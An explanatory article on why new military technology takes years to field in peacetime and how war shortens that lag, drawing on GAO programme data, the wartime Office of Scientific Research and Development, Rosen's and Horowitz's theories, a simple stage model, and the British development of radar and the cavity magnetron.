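# How war shortens the time it takes to field new military technology

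## Why does new military technology take years to field in peacetime?

Fielding means turning a working technology into equipment that ordinary military units own, can maintain and know how to fight with. In peacetime this commonly takes many years, even when the technology is well understood, but in some wars it has taken months. Historians, economists and defence officials have all tried to explain the difference, partly because governments would like to field equipment as quickly in peacetime.

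The fielding lag is the time from a working prototype, or from a commercial product already on sale, to effective use by ordinary units in useful numbers. It does not include the time needed to invent something. The US Air Force plans to put commercial jet engines, a long-established technology, on its B-52 bombers, yet the programme is expected to take 14 years from its start to a first usable capability. The lag also differs from the update cycle, which is the time between one fielded version of a system and the next. A drone unit may receive new software every few weeks, even though its army may have needed years to form, equip and train such units.

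### How long it takes

The B-52 figure comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and reviews the Pentagon's costliest weapons every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 75 "major defense acquisition programs", which are projects estimated to cost more than roughly $1 billion for development or $4.5 billion for procurement. Of these, 43 have reached initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have a minimum useful version of the system and can operate and maintain it. They took an average of 132 months (11 years) from the start of the program. Another 17 have not yet reached that stage and are expected to take an average of 149 months. The other 15 have no date for reaching it, or the date is classified.

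GAO's much-repeated figure of "over 12 years" matches the average for the 17 programmes that have yet to deliver, so it is a forecast. The average for all 60 programmes that have a date is about 137 months, or nearly eleven and a half years. The forecast may well be too low, because in the past year eight programmes postponed tests or production decisions without officially changing their delivery dates. The 12 years is the total time to delivery, but the headline of Peck's Military Times article, *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), misreports it as a delay.

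The GAO's eleven-year average overstates the fielding lag in some ways and understates it in others. It counts from the start of a programme, often before a working prototype exists, so it includes some development time. It stops when the first units can use the system, although the rest of the force is equipped later. It also leaves out cancelled programmes, such as a new ground control system for the GPS satellites, which the Space Force ended in April 2026 after spending more than 13 years and $7 billion on it. The sample consists of the largest projects, such as submarines, missiles and aircraft. It excludes small drones, most software and 23 expensive programmes on a separate fast track that is meant to take five years. The average is therefore good evidence that big American weapons arrive slowly, but much weaker evidence of how long an army needs to adopt something cheap.

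### Where the years go

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War, listed the steps between an idea and its use against an enemy (quoted in Gross and Sampat, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, 2022). They are research, engineering development, a first production run for field tests, engineering for quantity production, production, installation, maintenance, the development of tactics, and training. Peacetime adds two earlier steps that Bush did not list, agreeing on a requirement and finding the money. His wartime agency had an effectively unlimited budget, and he could approve an urgent project on the spot.

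A requirement is the official statement of what the equipment must do. American programmes have usually fixed it at the outset, together with a cost and a schedule, and then measured progress against them for a decade, so a system can be obsolete when it arrives. Funding adds further delay because Congress votes funds a year at a time, while the Pentagon plans its spending years ahead, and a product that turns up in between has no budget line. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a June report on waste, describes how programmes must secure long-range funding before anyone knows whether the product is feasible, and then commit the money quickly so that another programme does not get it. AI has met the same obstacle. The Pentagon created its Chief Digital and AI Office in 2021 partly to move "perpetually stalled prototypes" along, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the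 Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*. In December 2026, GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Acquisition* report found the services still struggling to coordinate requirements, funding and purchasing, which they have historically run as separate processes.

Research should be finished before a programme begins, but often it is not. GAO found that 18 of the 40 large programmes that entered the five-year fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature ones and reached full-rate production within five years. The comparison somewhat favours the F-15EX, because it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, but a programme that still has research to do cannot keep to a production schedule. There is a similar temptation to place orders before engineering is finished. The US Navy ordered six frigates, under contract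 options worth over $3.4 billion, before it had finished the basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them.

Trial production is difficult because someone has to build enough copies for a field test, and the copies have to perform as well as the laboratory model. For Bush's agency, that meant building anything from a single radar to thousands of rockets. The testers also have to understand the equipment. Gross and Sampat report that military testers without expert help often misused the devices or drew the wrong conclusions, and the agency ended up sending scientists into the field with the equipment. A peacetime programme can get this step wrong for years. The US Army has made three attempts since 2018 at an augmented-reality headset for infantry. It has nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, and most are going into storage because they do not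 meet soldiers' needs.

Large-scale production requires factories, suppliers and skilled workers, and a country that has bought few ships for some time will be short of all three. In February 2026, eight of the US Navy's major shipbuilding programmes were expected to deliver late, and five had at least one ship 42 months or more behind its contract date. Installing new equipment is a separate problem because it often has to go into an old ship or network. The Navy has spent about $3.7 billion since 2015 on modernising seven cruisers, but only three will complete the work. It began refitting the other four, then disposed of them before they could deploy again. Similarly, because the GPS ground system failed, the Space Force lacks the matching ground equipment to make full use of advanced functions on satellites already in orbit.

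Maintenance competes with new equipment for money. The Air Force spends money to keep much older KC-135 tankers flying while it waits for its late KC-46s, and GAO describes a loop in which spending on the old aircraft leaves less for fixing the new ones.

Tactics and training show up least in budgets, but they can take the longest to develop. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), uses the aircraft carrier as his main case. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and wanted the carrier's planes chiefly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. Carrier operations were hard to copy even after other navies knew how carriers should be used.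 By 2018, the Chinese navy had been working on them for two decades and was only beginning to be good at them, and the Soviet Union had tried for decades and failed.

### A single buyer, careers and the missing enemy

Dependence on a single buyer may also slow the fielding of new weapons. A defence ministry is usually the only domestic customer for a warship or a missile, and it also controls exports. A company with a promising design therefore has nowhere else to sell it and tends to wait for a contract. The ministry hesitates to abandon a poor supplier because it will need the shipyard again. After cutting its frigate order, the US Navy planned to use $2.0 billion to find other work for the builder and to train and retain its workforce. On the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon paid fees for punctual delivery, but the contractor could deliver aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of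 the fee. These cases fit the explanation, but they do not show how many months a single buyer adds.

Officers' career interests also slow adoption. Officers rise by mastering the equipment their service already has, and a new weapon can make that expertise less valuable. Horowitz points to the US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots and has been relatively hesitant about uninhabited aircraft. He also cites the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it without a pilot, which the US military declined to fund further. He interprets that decision as bureaucratic resistance, but cost and changing plans could also explain part of it, and one cancelled aircraft is not enough evidence to tell which mattered most. He adopts a remedy from Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, which is to change who gets promoted so that people with the new expertise gain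 authority. This is also slow, because officers are promoted one rank at a time.

The argument over careers stems from a shortage of evidence. West Point's Modern War Institute, summarising an article by its fellow Nina Kollars, says that peacetime innovation is mostly top-down because no opponent is reacting on a battlefield. Planners must bet on the technology, training and force structure that a future war will demand. An admiral who believes in battleships is hard to prove wrong when no one is sinking them. Exercises help, but the same organisation writes their rules. Long success makes the problem worse. A Carnegie Endowment report on AI in the US military (2026) traces entrenched habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base to decades of American pre-eminence. War provides the missing evidence, though with losses, and removes only some of the other delays.

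### Which delays are worth having

Reformers want to cut testing more often than any other source of delay, but it is also the best justified. Before a major system goes beyond low-rate production, US law requires the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to give an opinion on whether it has been tested adequately, under realistic combat conditions and with typical soldiers. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* examined 115 programmes that had slipped by six months or more. In 87 of them, tests had exposed faults that had to be fixed. Problems running the tests contributed to delays in 26 programmes, but were never the only cause. Funding, scheduling or management problems contributed in 72, and problems with manufacturing, software, integration or quality control in 61. This last group had the strongest statistical link to the length of the delay.

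The office was defending its own work, and its choice of sample limits what the numbers can prove. Testing that was in a programme's original schedule does not count as a delay. The study is therefore persuasive evidence that tests seldom make programmes late, but it does not show how much sooner equipment would arrive without them. The benefit of testing is easier to show. A US Navy system for helping helicopters target small fast boats appeared to meet its requirements when analysts averaged all the trial results. A closer analysis revealed that it fell well short in one set of conditions, which a crew would otherwise have discovered in combat.

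The Pentagon has since reduced this protection by cutting nearly 100 civilian posts at the test office in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports the remaining staff as saying that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They have an interest in saying so, but they also have 173 programmes to monitor and say they lack the expertise for some of them.

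A second kind of delay with some value is reluctance to commit. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that when the Pentagon has rebuilt its forces around a technology that looked transformative, it has usually overcorrected, then found the change costly and hard to undo. On this view, slow adoption of AI is partly a safeguard, even if inertia produced it. The argument is persuasive for an army that has not yet chosen a technology, but it does little to justify delay in a programme that fixes its requirement in the first year and delivers in the twelfth, because that programme committed early. Waiting for the next budget, or refitting ships that the Navy then scraps, is harder to defend. Formal budgets do let a legislature see and refuse what it is paying for, but this oversight hardly requires a programme to take twelve years.

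### Why some technologies spread faster than others

Some military technologies take longer to field than others. Horowitz's general explanation, adoption capacity theory, is that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it.

Cost depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether civilians also want the technology. Railways moved armies in the nineteenth century, but commercial demand for fast shipping got dense networks built around the world, so no country could keep a lasting military lead in them. Stealth aircraft have no civilian customers and are expensive and complex, so few countries can copy them. Horowitz's organisational test is whether an innovation disturbs what a service regards as its central task or the standing of its elite. Two uses of similar AI can differ greatly on this test. Project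 Maven, a Pentagon effort to have software sort through drone video, threatened no high-status job and was comparatively easy to adopt. Replacing a small fleet of crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would be far more disruptive, even if the software were ready.

Horowitz's theory concerns how innovations spread between countries, whereas the fielding lag is a delay within one country. The two are connected because the first country to adopt a technology gains little if rivals can quickly follow, but keeps its edge for longer if adoption is slow and difficult. That country need not be the inventor, as the Royal Navy found, because adopting an innovation often disrupts a leading force the most. Outsiders can rarely tell how much change an organisation will tolerate until it has tried, so Horowitz concedes that explanations based on military culture risk being circular. He built the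 theory on large, finished innovations such as carrier warfare, and says it needs adapting before it fits AI.

The length of the lag now matters most for AI, because it affects whether countries should race to build the most advanced systems. According to the slow-integration argument, militaries adopt AI so slowly that building advanced AI first would bring little early military advantage. Countries would then have less reason to race, provided that the lag observed in peacetime would also hold in a crisis.

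## What does war change, and which delays does it leave?

War speeds up fielding mainly by cutting the time programmes spend waiting for money, approval and test results. It does less to shorten the time factories need to build equipment and soldiers need to learn to use it. The time saved therefore depends on how much of a weapon's peacetime delay comes from waiting.

The best-documented case is the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency under Vannevar Bush that organised American civilian research for the Second World War. President Roosevelt approved its forerunner, a committee of eight, in June 1940, about eighteen months before the United States entered the war. A year later he turned it into OSRD and made it responsible for development as well as research. OSRD contracted the work out to universities and companies, and at its peak it had about 1,500 staff.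 Gross and Sampat reconstructed how it worked partly from the accounts of people who ran it, and they advise caution because some of those people had policies to promote.

### Money and waived rules

OSRD's budget was $6.2 million in 1940–41, $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a 23-fold rise in two years. By the middle of 1946 it had spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. With this money, promising projects did not have to wait for a place in next year's budget, which was one of the main delays in peacetime. But money could not produce more physicists, and by October 1941, before the country was at war, OSRD's research had already involved 78 per cent of America's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. Gross and Sampat conclude that people were scarcer than funds, so a further large increase in the budget would probably have sped up the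 work much less than the first did.

The agency also got work started quickly. It could review a proposal and send the contractor a letter of intent within a week, and contractors almost always began work weeks or months before the contract was signed. Each contract specified a problem and a due date for the final report, but left the method to the researchers. Contracts often ran for only six months, with an informal understanding that they would be extended if the work progressed well. OSRD chose contractors for speed and quality, which favoured institutions that already had the staff and equipment. MIT alone received 23 per cent of the research money, and ten universities received more than 60 per cent. OSRD's leaders chose this approach even though they expected criticism for it.

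Patents took longer to settle. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign them, even in a national emergency. After long negotiations, OSRD gave many companies the first right to patent what they invented and kept a free licence for military use. OSRD also had the advantage of being new, so it had few rules to waive, whereas an established defence ministry has to suspend procedures that its staff have spent their careers following.

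### Several solutions at once, and production before proof

In May 1942 OSRD was funding five ways of making material for an atomic bomb. Three separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, using centrifuges, diffusion or electromagnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors, one using graphite and the other heavy water. Nobody knew which would work on a large scale, but the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five without waiting to find out. Bush recommended that the Army do the construction.

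The first controlled chain reaction came only that December, in an experimental reactor that would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. OSRD had dropped the centrifuge by the spring of 1943 and abandoned heavy water soon afterwards. The Army took over the three remaining methods in May 1943, and the first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945, just over three years after the five-way contest began.

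To see why parallel work is faster, suppose that each of five methods takes a year to try and has an independent one-in-three chance of working. Trying one method gives a 33 per cent chance of success within the year. Trying all five gives 87 per cent, at five times the cost, and most of that money goes on methods nobody will use. Gross and Sampat argue in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (2021) that this can still be the efficient choice in a crisis, because spending too much does far less harm than spending too little and losing. The same reasoning supports building factories for a technology that may fail. In peacetime a month's delay does less harm, so the waste is harder to defend. The US Navy took a similar risk when it ordered frigates before finishing their design, but it had no emergency to justify it.

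Parallel projects can also slow each other down. OSRD's medical committee backed two ways of making penicillin, growing it in mould and synthesising it chemically. The mould route succeeded, and American production rose from 40 million units a month in 1942 to 117.5 billion in June 1944. At about a million units per patient, that was enough to treat roughly 40 people a month at first and more than 117,000 by the end. Chemists did not find a practical synthesis during the war, but the prospect of one allegedly made firms slower to invest in mould plants, because a cheap synthetic drug would have made the plants worthless. A government that funds rival solutions may therefore also have to insure the companies that build the factories against this risk.

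OSRD's malaria programme tested over 14,000 compounds on animals, but its most important discovery, chloroquine, came too late for the war. Atabrine protected the troops instead. It had been on sale before the war, but soldiers disliked its side effects. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered its use in his command, and by 1944 malaria cases had fallen sharply. The problem in this case was getting soldiers to take an existing drug, which a general could solve by ordering them to take it.

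Wartime agencies tend to choose projects they can finish. Bush gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because he thought it had a better chance of being ready for use in the Second World War. Mature technology also had an advantage in the First World War. Lynch (2021), in *Accelerating Adaptation on the Western Front and Today*, points out that private companies had already developed aircraft and motor vehicles far enough for armies to turn them into prototypes quickly. Famous wartime successes are therefore a biased sample. They show how fast a country can field a technology that is nearly ready, but are little evidence of how fast it can field one that still needs basic research.

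### Users, evidence and losses

Each OSRD research division had military liaison officers, who passed on what the forces needed, arranged field tests and helped to move finished designs into large-scale production. The services kept reassigning these officers, which weakened the arrangement. OSRD also sent scientists to the front through its Office of Field Service, at first to test equipment and later to help units use it. These scientists had to deal with soldiers who stopped trusting a device after it failed once, and with others who used it for jobs it could not do. In peacetime both mistakes can go unnoticed until a large order has arrived, as the US Army found with nearly 10,000 unsuitable headsets.

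Combat also supplies the evidence that peacetime exercises lack. The historian Williamson Murray, in *Military Adaptation in War* (2011), warns that this evidence helps only armed forces willing to learn from it. Most, in his judgement, first try to make the war fit their earlier expectations and change only after heavy losses. He traces this to peacetime habits. The Royal Air Force, for example, avoided the question of whether its bombers could find their targets both before the Second World War and in the war's early years.

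Heavy fighting can also displace established officers. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, summarises the argument that combat losses bring in new commanders who are readier to accept new methods. He doubts that America's wars after 2001 had this effect, since officer casualties were low. Those wars were also a poor test of weapons that the Pentagon was developing to fight another major power. A country can therefore be at war for many years without learning whether its most important new equipment works.

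People at war also accept more failures and more deaths. In *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, Kline and Dexter (2016) describe an OSRD project to build a glowing balloon to terrify Japanese soldiers, which began in May 1943 and was abandoned by November. By the end of May 1943, OSRD had acknowledged ten deaths connected with its work. A year later, a flamethrower exploded during a test and killed four people. Its pressure vessel was badly welded and did not meet industry standards, but OSRD described the accident in a memorandum as the sort of mishap that may happen in dangerous research "performed at an accelerated pace".

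Development still took time, even with this tolerance. In November 1943 the American wartime intelligence service asked for a foul-smelling liquid to use against the Japanese. Researchers had a first formula by February 1944, but late that year they decided its smell would be ineffective and turned to a different mixture. Glass containers also broke, and tubes leaked. The intelligence service shipped 500 tubes of each formula in February 1945, 15 months after the request.

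### How far the example of OSRD carries

Gross and Sampat think OSRD is most relevant to acute crises, and they see several limits to copying it. OSRD's main users were the armed forces, which could say what they needed and buy it, whereas in the COVID-19 pandemic many users were private. The country's research system was also small enough for one agency to direct. OSRD could list the few dozen universities and few hundred firms that mattered, while today thousands of firms and nearly 300 American universities do research, and much of the expertise is abroad. Politics was less divided in the 1940s, and with over ten million Americans conscripted, nearly every scientist had a friend or relative in uniform. Bush warned in 1945 against continuing wartime methods in peacetime, though Gross and Sampat attribute some of his caution to his conservative dislike of government control over science.

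The evidence is also limited because OSRD was a single successful organisation on the winning side of a war, and its history contains no comparison with a similar agency that failed. Gross and Sampat list failed crisis programmes among the subjects that still need study. Their account is good evidence that the mechanisms existed and that the participants valued them, but it is not enough to work out how many months each one saved.

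### Innovation and adaptation

Murray distinguishes innovation, which happens in peacetime, from adaptation, which happens in war. In peacetime, an armed force has time to think but no enemy to test its ideas against. In war, it can learn from the results of combat, but it has little time and the enemy is changing too. Both kinds of change are difficult because armies depend on obedience, while change depends on subordinates questioning their superiors' beliefs. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, peacetime innovation mostly comes from the top, while adaptation tends to begin with the units doing the fighting.

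The division between peacetime innovation and wartime adaptation is not strict. *An Adaptive, Innovative ADF*, an article on the Australian Defence Force, argues that armed forces often adapt in peacetime to a rival's new weapons, and that some major innovations began during wars. It proposes defining adaptation as a response to a new challenge, whenever the challenge appears. A review in the Diplomatic Courier calls the division artificial because the Pentagon never moved fully onto a war footing for its recent conflicts. Being at war does not by itself shorten the fielding lag, since an army can be fighting abroad while its purchasing offices at home work at their usual pace.

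### Rosen's argument that wars end too soon

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen (1994) rejects the complaint that armed forces always prepare to fight the last war, but he is much less confident about what they can change once a war has begun. He defines innovation as a change in how a main branch of a force fights, or the creation of a new branch, and he calls getting better at an existing task reform. By these definitions, a better radio is a reform, while building a navy around aircraft carriers is an innovation.

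Course notes on *Winning the Next War* divide Rosen's account of wartime innovation into three steps. An armed force must first find a new measure of success, because the old one may make the new weapon look useless. It must then collect information about that measure, often from inside enemy territory. Finally, it must build and train the new force before the war is decided. The first two steps can use up most of the available time. Rosen therefore finds that wartime innovation is usually slower, later and less decisive than peacetime innovation.

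Rosen's first case is the British tank, which entered combat in September 1916 but failed to achieve the breakthrough its supporters wanted. The British army was by then fighting a war of attrition, in which it needed to measure how many of its own men it lost for a given result. It was slow to do so, and its estimates of German casualties were poor. Rosen argues that the tank's value became clear only when the army compared battles by how many men it lost in them, notably after Cambrai in late 1917. According to Lynch, about 450 tanks and six infantry divisions advanced seven kilometres there, although the attack eventually failed. Tanks contributed heavily to the Allied breakthroughs of 1918, the war's last year.

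American submarine crews changed their tactics faster. Their captains had trained before the Second World War to stay hidden and support the battle fleet, but Japanese merchant ships turned out to be the best targets. The Navy replaced cautious captains with younger, more aggressive ones, who were disproportionately successful. Individual crews could learn in months, but the Navy took much longer to understand what the sinkings were doing to Japan's economy. The headquarters that allocated the submarines was still measuring the wrong thing, so the Navy underused the campaign.

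Rosen's third case is the bombing of Germany, for which analysts had to work out which industries Germany could least do without. They overestimated the effect of destroying ball-bearing factories and were late to recognise the importance of oil. Long-range escort fighters, which carried extra fuel in droppable tanks, succeeded partly because the Germans happened to move their own fighters in a way that helped. Rosen concludes that the American air commander, Henry Arnold, "got lucky".

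These cases are persuasive about new kinds of warfare, but they are weaker evidence about new equipment for a task that a force already understands. A unit can adopt a better gas mask, for example, without a new theory of victory. There are also only three cases, all chosen by one author and all from wars between industrial states.

In *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko of the Ukrainian armed forces argues that Rosen's limits no longer apply. His evidence is that Ukraine created a separate branch for drones and other uncrewed systems in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. He attributes this to commercial technology, instant communication and a threat to the country's survival. The new branch meets Rosen's definition of a major innovation, but it is weaker evidence that wartime innovation is now faster,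 because the tank also took about two years to go from its first battle to a major part in victory. Ukraine had also been fighting since 2014. Rosen never said that innovation during war was impossible, and a long enough war gives an army time to finish it.

Zhuiko's argument is stronger against Rosen's earlier claim that armed services change at the pace of generations, however fast technology moves. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen’s “New Ways of War”* (2014) summarises the 1988 essay in which Rosen made this claim. Two years is far less than a generation, even if a new branch needs longer to develop its own senior officers.

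### Adding up the stages

A simple model shows why large improvements in some stages can produce a modest improvement overall. Each stage *i* takes *t*ᵢ months in peacetime, and war makes it *s*ᵢ times faster. If the stages follow one another, the total wartime lag is

*T* = *t*₁/*s*₁ + *t*₂/*s*₂ + … + *t*ₙ/*s*ₙ

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any real programme.

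| Stage | Peacetime (months) | Speed-up | Wartime (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and budget | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| Development | 48 | 4 | 12 |
| Testing | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Production and installation | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Training and tactics | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 156 | 3.8 | 41 |

War makes the first stage 18 times faster here, but the whole process only 3.8 times faster. Production and training speed up less than the other stages, so their share of the total time rises from 31 per cent in peace to 59 per cent in war. Abolishing the requirement and testing stages in wartime would shorten the process by only five months, from 41 to 36. Doubling the speed of training would save six months, and the equipment would still be tested. A reform that cuts paperwork can therefore help a great deal in peacetime but hardly at all in a war that has already removed the paperwork.

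A programme that started on the day of Pearl Harbor and followed this 41-month schedule would have finished in May 1945, the month Germany surrendered. This example illustrates Rosen's argument and explains why wartime governments overlap the stages.

When stages overlap, the total time is less than their sum. Suppose that production starts six months before testing ends, and that training starts six months into production, using the first equipment off the line. The programme would then take 29 months instead of 41 and finish in May 1944. If every stage could start on the first day, the lag would be 12 months, the length of the longest stage, but soldiers cannot train until some version of the equipment exists.

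Overlap also risks rework, because if a late test reveals a fault, the factory has to rebuild what it has already made. If starting production early saves six months but carries a one-in-three chance of a fault that adds nine months of rebuilding, the average saving is three months. With an even chance of an 18-month rebuild, the early start would lose three months on average. Overlap works best for a mature design. A peacetime programme could also use it if its funders were willing to pay for the rework.

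The model wrongly treats the stages as independent. A country that speeds up hundreds of projects at once makes them compete for the same engineers, materials and factories, so war can slow some stages down. The model also ends when the equipment reaches the troops, so it leaves out the enemy's response. The head of the American air service reported at the end of the First World War that few types of fighter had stayed superior for more than six months. The Signal (2025) describes a broader argument by Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College that armies copy and counter new technology so quickly that the benefit of having it first soon fades. If he is right, updating equipment quickly may matter as much as fielding it quickly.

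The last stage also varies widely between technologies. Gross and Sampat judge that new medicines and the atomic bomb were relatively easy to fit into what the armed forces already did. Fielding radar required not only a working set but also a trained corps of operators and broader changes in military strategy.

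## How fast was radar fielded in the Second World War?

Britain took about four years to turn its first radar experiment into a working air-defence network, which it finished before the Second World War began. During the war, a far more precise kind of radar went from a first laboratory device to trials at sea and in the air in 13 months, and reached night fighters after about two years. Both projects drew heavily on peacetime science and industry, so the war explains only part of the faster pace.

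### How radar works

A radar set transmits short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes from solid objects. The waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second, so an echo that returns after a thousandth of a second has come from something 150 kilometres away. Direction is harder to measure. A radar can find it by concentrating the waves into a beam and noting where the aerial is pointing when an echo returns. The width of the beam, in radians, is roughly λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the aerial. For a beam of 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, a radar with a wavelength of 10 metres needs an aerial 100 metres across. At 10 centimetres it needs an aerial only one metre across, which fits on an aircraft. For an aerial of a given size, a shorter wavelength gives a narrower beam, so the radar can distinguish two ships that would merge in a broader beam.

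Airborne radar also needed short wavelengths because a broad beam strikes the ground, and beyond a certain distance the strong ground echo hides the weak echo from another aircraft. According to Redhead's *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada* (2001), British scientists working on airborne radar had repeatedly asked for shorter wavelengths for this reason. The obstacle was that transmitter power in the 1930s fell rapidly at wavelengths below about 1.5 metres.

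### Chain Home

In Royal Air Force exercises in the summer of 1934, fighters failed to intercept half the bombers that attacked in daylight. Germany was building up its air force, and the Air Ministry asked a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College, to find a better defence. The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran the government's Radio Research Station, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. He replied that they could not, but might reveal an aircraft's position. On 26 February 1935 his team set up a receiver near a BBC transmitter at Daventry while a Heyford bomber flew up and down the beam. They could observe the bomber over about eight miles, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015).

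That test led to Chain Home, a line of radar stations along the coast. Most of the later dates in this table come from DeGering's *Radar Contact*, a history of American fighter control that also covers the British system the Americans copied. The intervals run from calendar month to calendar month.

| Date | Step | Months since previous step | Months since Daventry |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1935 | Daventry test | – | 0 |
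| July 1935 | Pulsed radar tracks aircraft at 34 miles | 5 | 5 |
| September 1935 | Watson-Watt proposes a chain of stations | 2 | 7 |
| March 1937 | RAF takes over the first station | 18 | 25 |
| August 1937 | Air exercise with three stations; order for 20 more | 5 | 30 |
| April 1939 | Chain begins a constant watch | 20 | 50 |
| July 1940 | Battle of Britain begins | 15 | 65 |

The Daventry equipment used a borrowed broadcasting transmitter and could not measure distance, so it was not yet a radar. The first working prototype was the pulsed set of July 1935, which makes the fielding lag 45 months. That is about a third of the GAO's average for large American programmes today, although the two figures are only loosely comparable. IMechE's *Radar and the development of the cavity magnetron* counts 20 stations in 1939, while Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* gives about 25 at the outbreak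 of war and DeGering gives 29 in April. The figures may cover different kinds of station.

The Air Ministry saved time by committing to radar early. It approved the first five stations, at a cost of £60,000, before a prototype station existed, and ordered 20 more after an exercise with only three stations. By 1939 the network had cost about £10 million. Wartime governments overlap stages in the same way, with the usual risk of early failures. The first station's first air exercise, held in September 1936 when shortages had left it with a single transmitter tower, was a disaster.

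Chain Home's designers also accepted a long wavelength of 10 to 13 metres, which required steel towers 350 feet high. Each station sent radio waves over a wide area instead of sweeping a narrow beam across the sky. It found an aircraft's direction by comparing the signals in crossed aerials, and the aircraft's height by comparing the signals in aerials at different levels. Air of Authority, a website on the history of the RAF's organisation, judges the equipment inferior in many ways to German radar of the time, but the organisation around it superior.

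Work on that organisation started before there was a usable radar station. In August 1936 Tizard asked a small group at Biggin Hill, an RAF airfield near London, to work out how a controller on the ground could steer a fighter towards a bomber. In their first method, the controller drew a line between the two aircraft, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and set the fighter's course at the same angle to the line. If both flew at the same speed, their paths formed an isosceles triangle and they would meet at its tip. The method became difficult when the bombers changed course, because the plots arrived late. During one trial the station commander saw that the calculated course was wrong and called out a correction by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could rely largely on judgement. After about a year of trials,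 the best controllers could handle four interceptions at once.

Radar reports also had to be combined, because neighbouring stations often reported the same raid at slightly different positions, and a commander who received every report would have counted too many enemies. From 1937 a group at the Bawdsey radar research station developed a "filter room", where staff merged the reports into one track for each raid. Fighter Command's headquarters passed the tracks to regional groups and then to local sectors, whose controllers spoke to the pilots by radio. A sector needed a new position for each raid every minute. Part of this structure was older than radar, because Britain had built observer posts and plotting rooms to defend against German bombers in the First World War.

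When the Battle of Britain began, the RAF had been practising continuously with its radar network for more than a year. The system still had weaknesses. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* notes that its radars faced out to sea and lost raiders once they crossed the coast. On 15 August 1940, less experienced operators in the north estimated a raid of more than 100 aircraft at about 30. Historians disagree about how much radar decided the battle, and *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* lists its "pivotal role" among three myths. That dispute does not affect the date at which the network was ready.

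The war did speed up one improvement. Chain Home could not guide a fighter close enough to a bomber to find it in the dark. Engineers developed a rotating aerial and a screen that displayed aircraft as if on a map, so that a controller could watch both the fighter and its target. Researchers built the first sets in the spring of 1940, the RAF had one on watch by 18 October, and DeGering counts 12 by January 1941. The period from spring to January, about nine months, is a fair measure of how long it took to update an existing system for which the RAF already had controllers, telephone lines and radio procedures.

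### The cavity magnetron

The missing transmitter was a magnetron, a vacuum tube that produces radio waves by using a magnetic field to bend a stream of electrons past a metal block. Soon after the war began, an Admiralty committee paid physicists at Birmingham University to develop a transmitter for a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Most of the team worked on a rival device, the klystron. John Randall and Harry Boot, who had little other work, turned to the magnetron and settled the basic design in one afternoon in November 1939. They cut resonant cavities into a solid copper block. Because the block also formed the wall of the vacuum tube, it was easier to cool. On 21 February 1940 their magnetron produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres. Grant's *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar* reports that practical magnetrons before the war had generally produced about 10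 watts.

The Birmingham device was no use in an aircraft because its joints were closed with sealing wax, a pump had to run constantly to maintain its vacuum, and its magnet was a large laboratory electromagnet. In April the Admiralty gave the problem to the General Electric Company (GEC), a British firm unrelated to the American General Electric. Eric Megaw's group at GEC's Wembley laboratories sealed the tube, substituted a permanent magnet and ran the device in short, very powerful pulses. In early May a French engineer, Maurice Ponte, brought to Britain a magnetron with a large oxide-coated cathode, the part that gives off electrons. British engineers had thought such a coating would not survive inside a magnetron. GEC adopted it, and peak power rose from 5 kilowatts at the start of July to about 10 in August and as much as 100 in September.

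GEC's laboratory made the first units itself because there was no time to move the design to a factory before meeting the earliest demands, according to IET's *GEC Wembley Laboratories and the Cavity Magnetron*. The staff drilled several of the copper blocks using the chamber of a Colt revolver as a guide, which happened to be the right size.

| Date | Step | Months since previous step | Months since first magnetron |
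|---|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | Birmingham magnetron first works | – | 0 |
| June 1940 | GEC tests a prototype fit for operational use | 4 | 4 |
| September 1940 | Experimental set on shore detects a surfaced submarine at 11 km | 3 | 7 |
| March 1941 | Flight trials; naval Type 271 goes to sea | 6 | 13 |
| Early 1942 | Centimetric radar in night fighters | about 11 | about 24 |
| Early 1943 | Ground-mapping radar in bombers | about 12 | about 36 |

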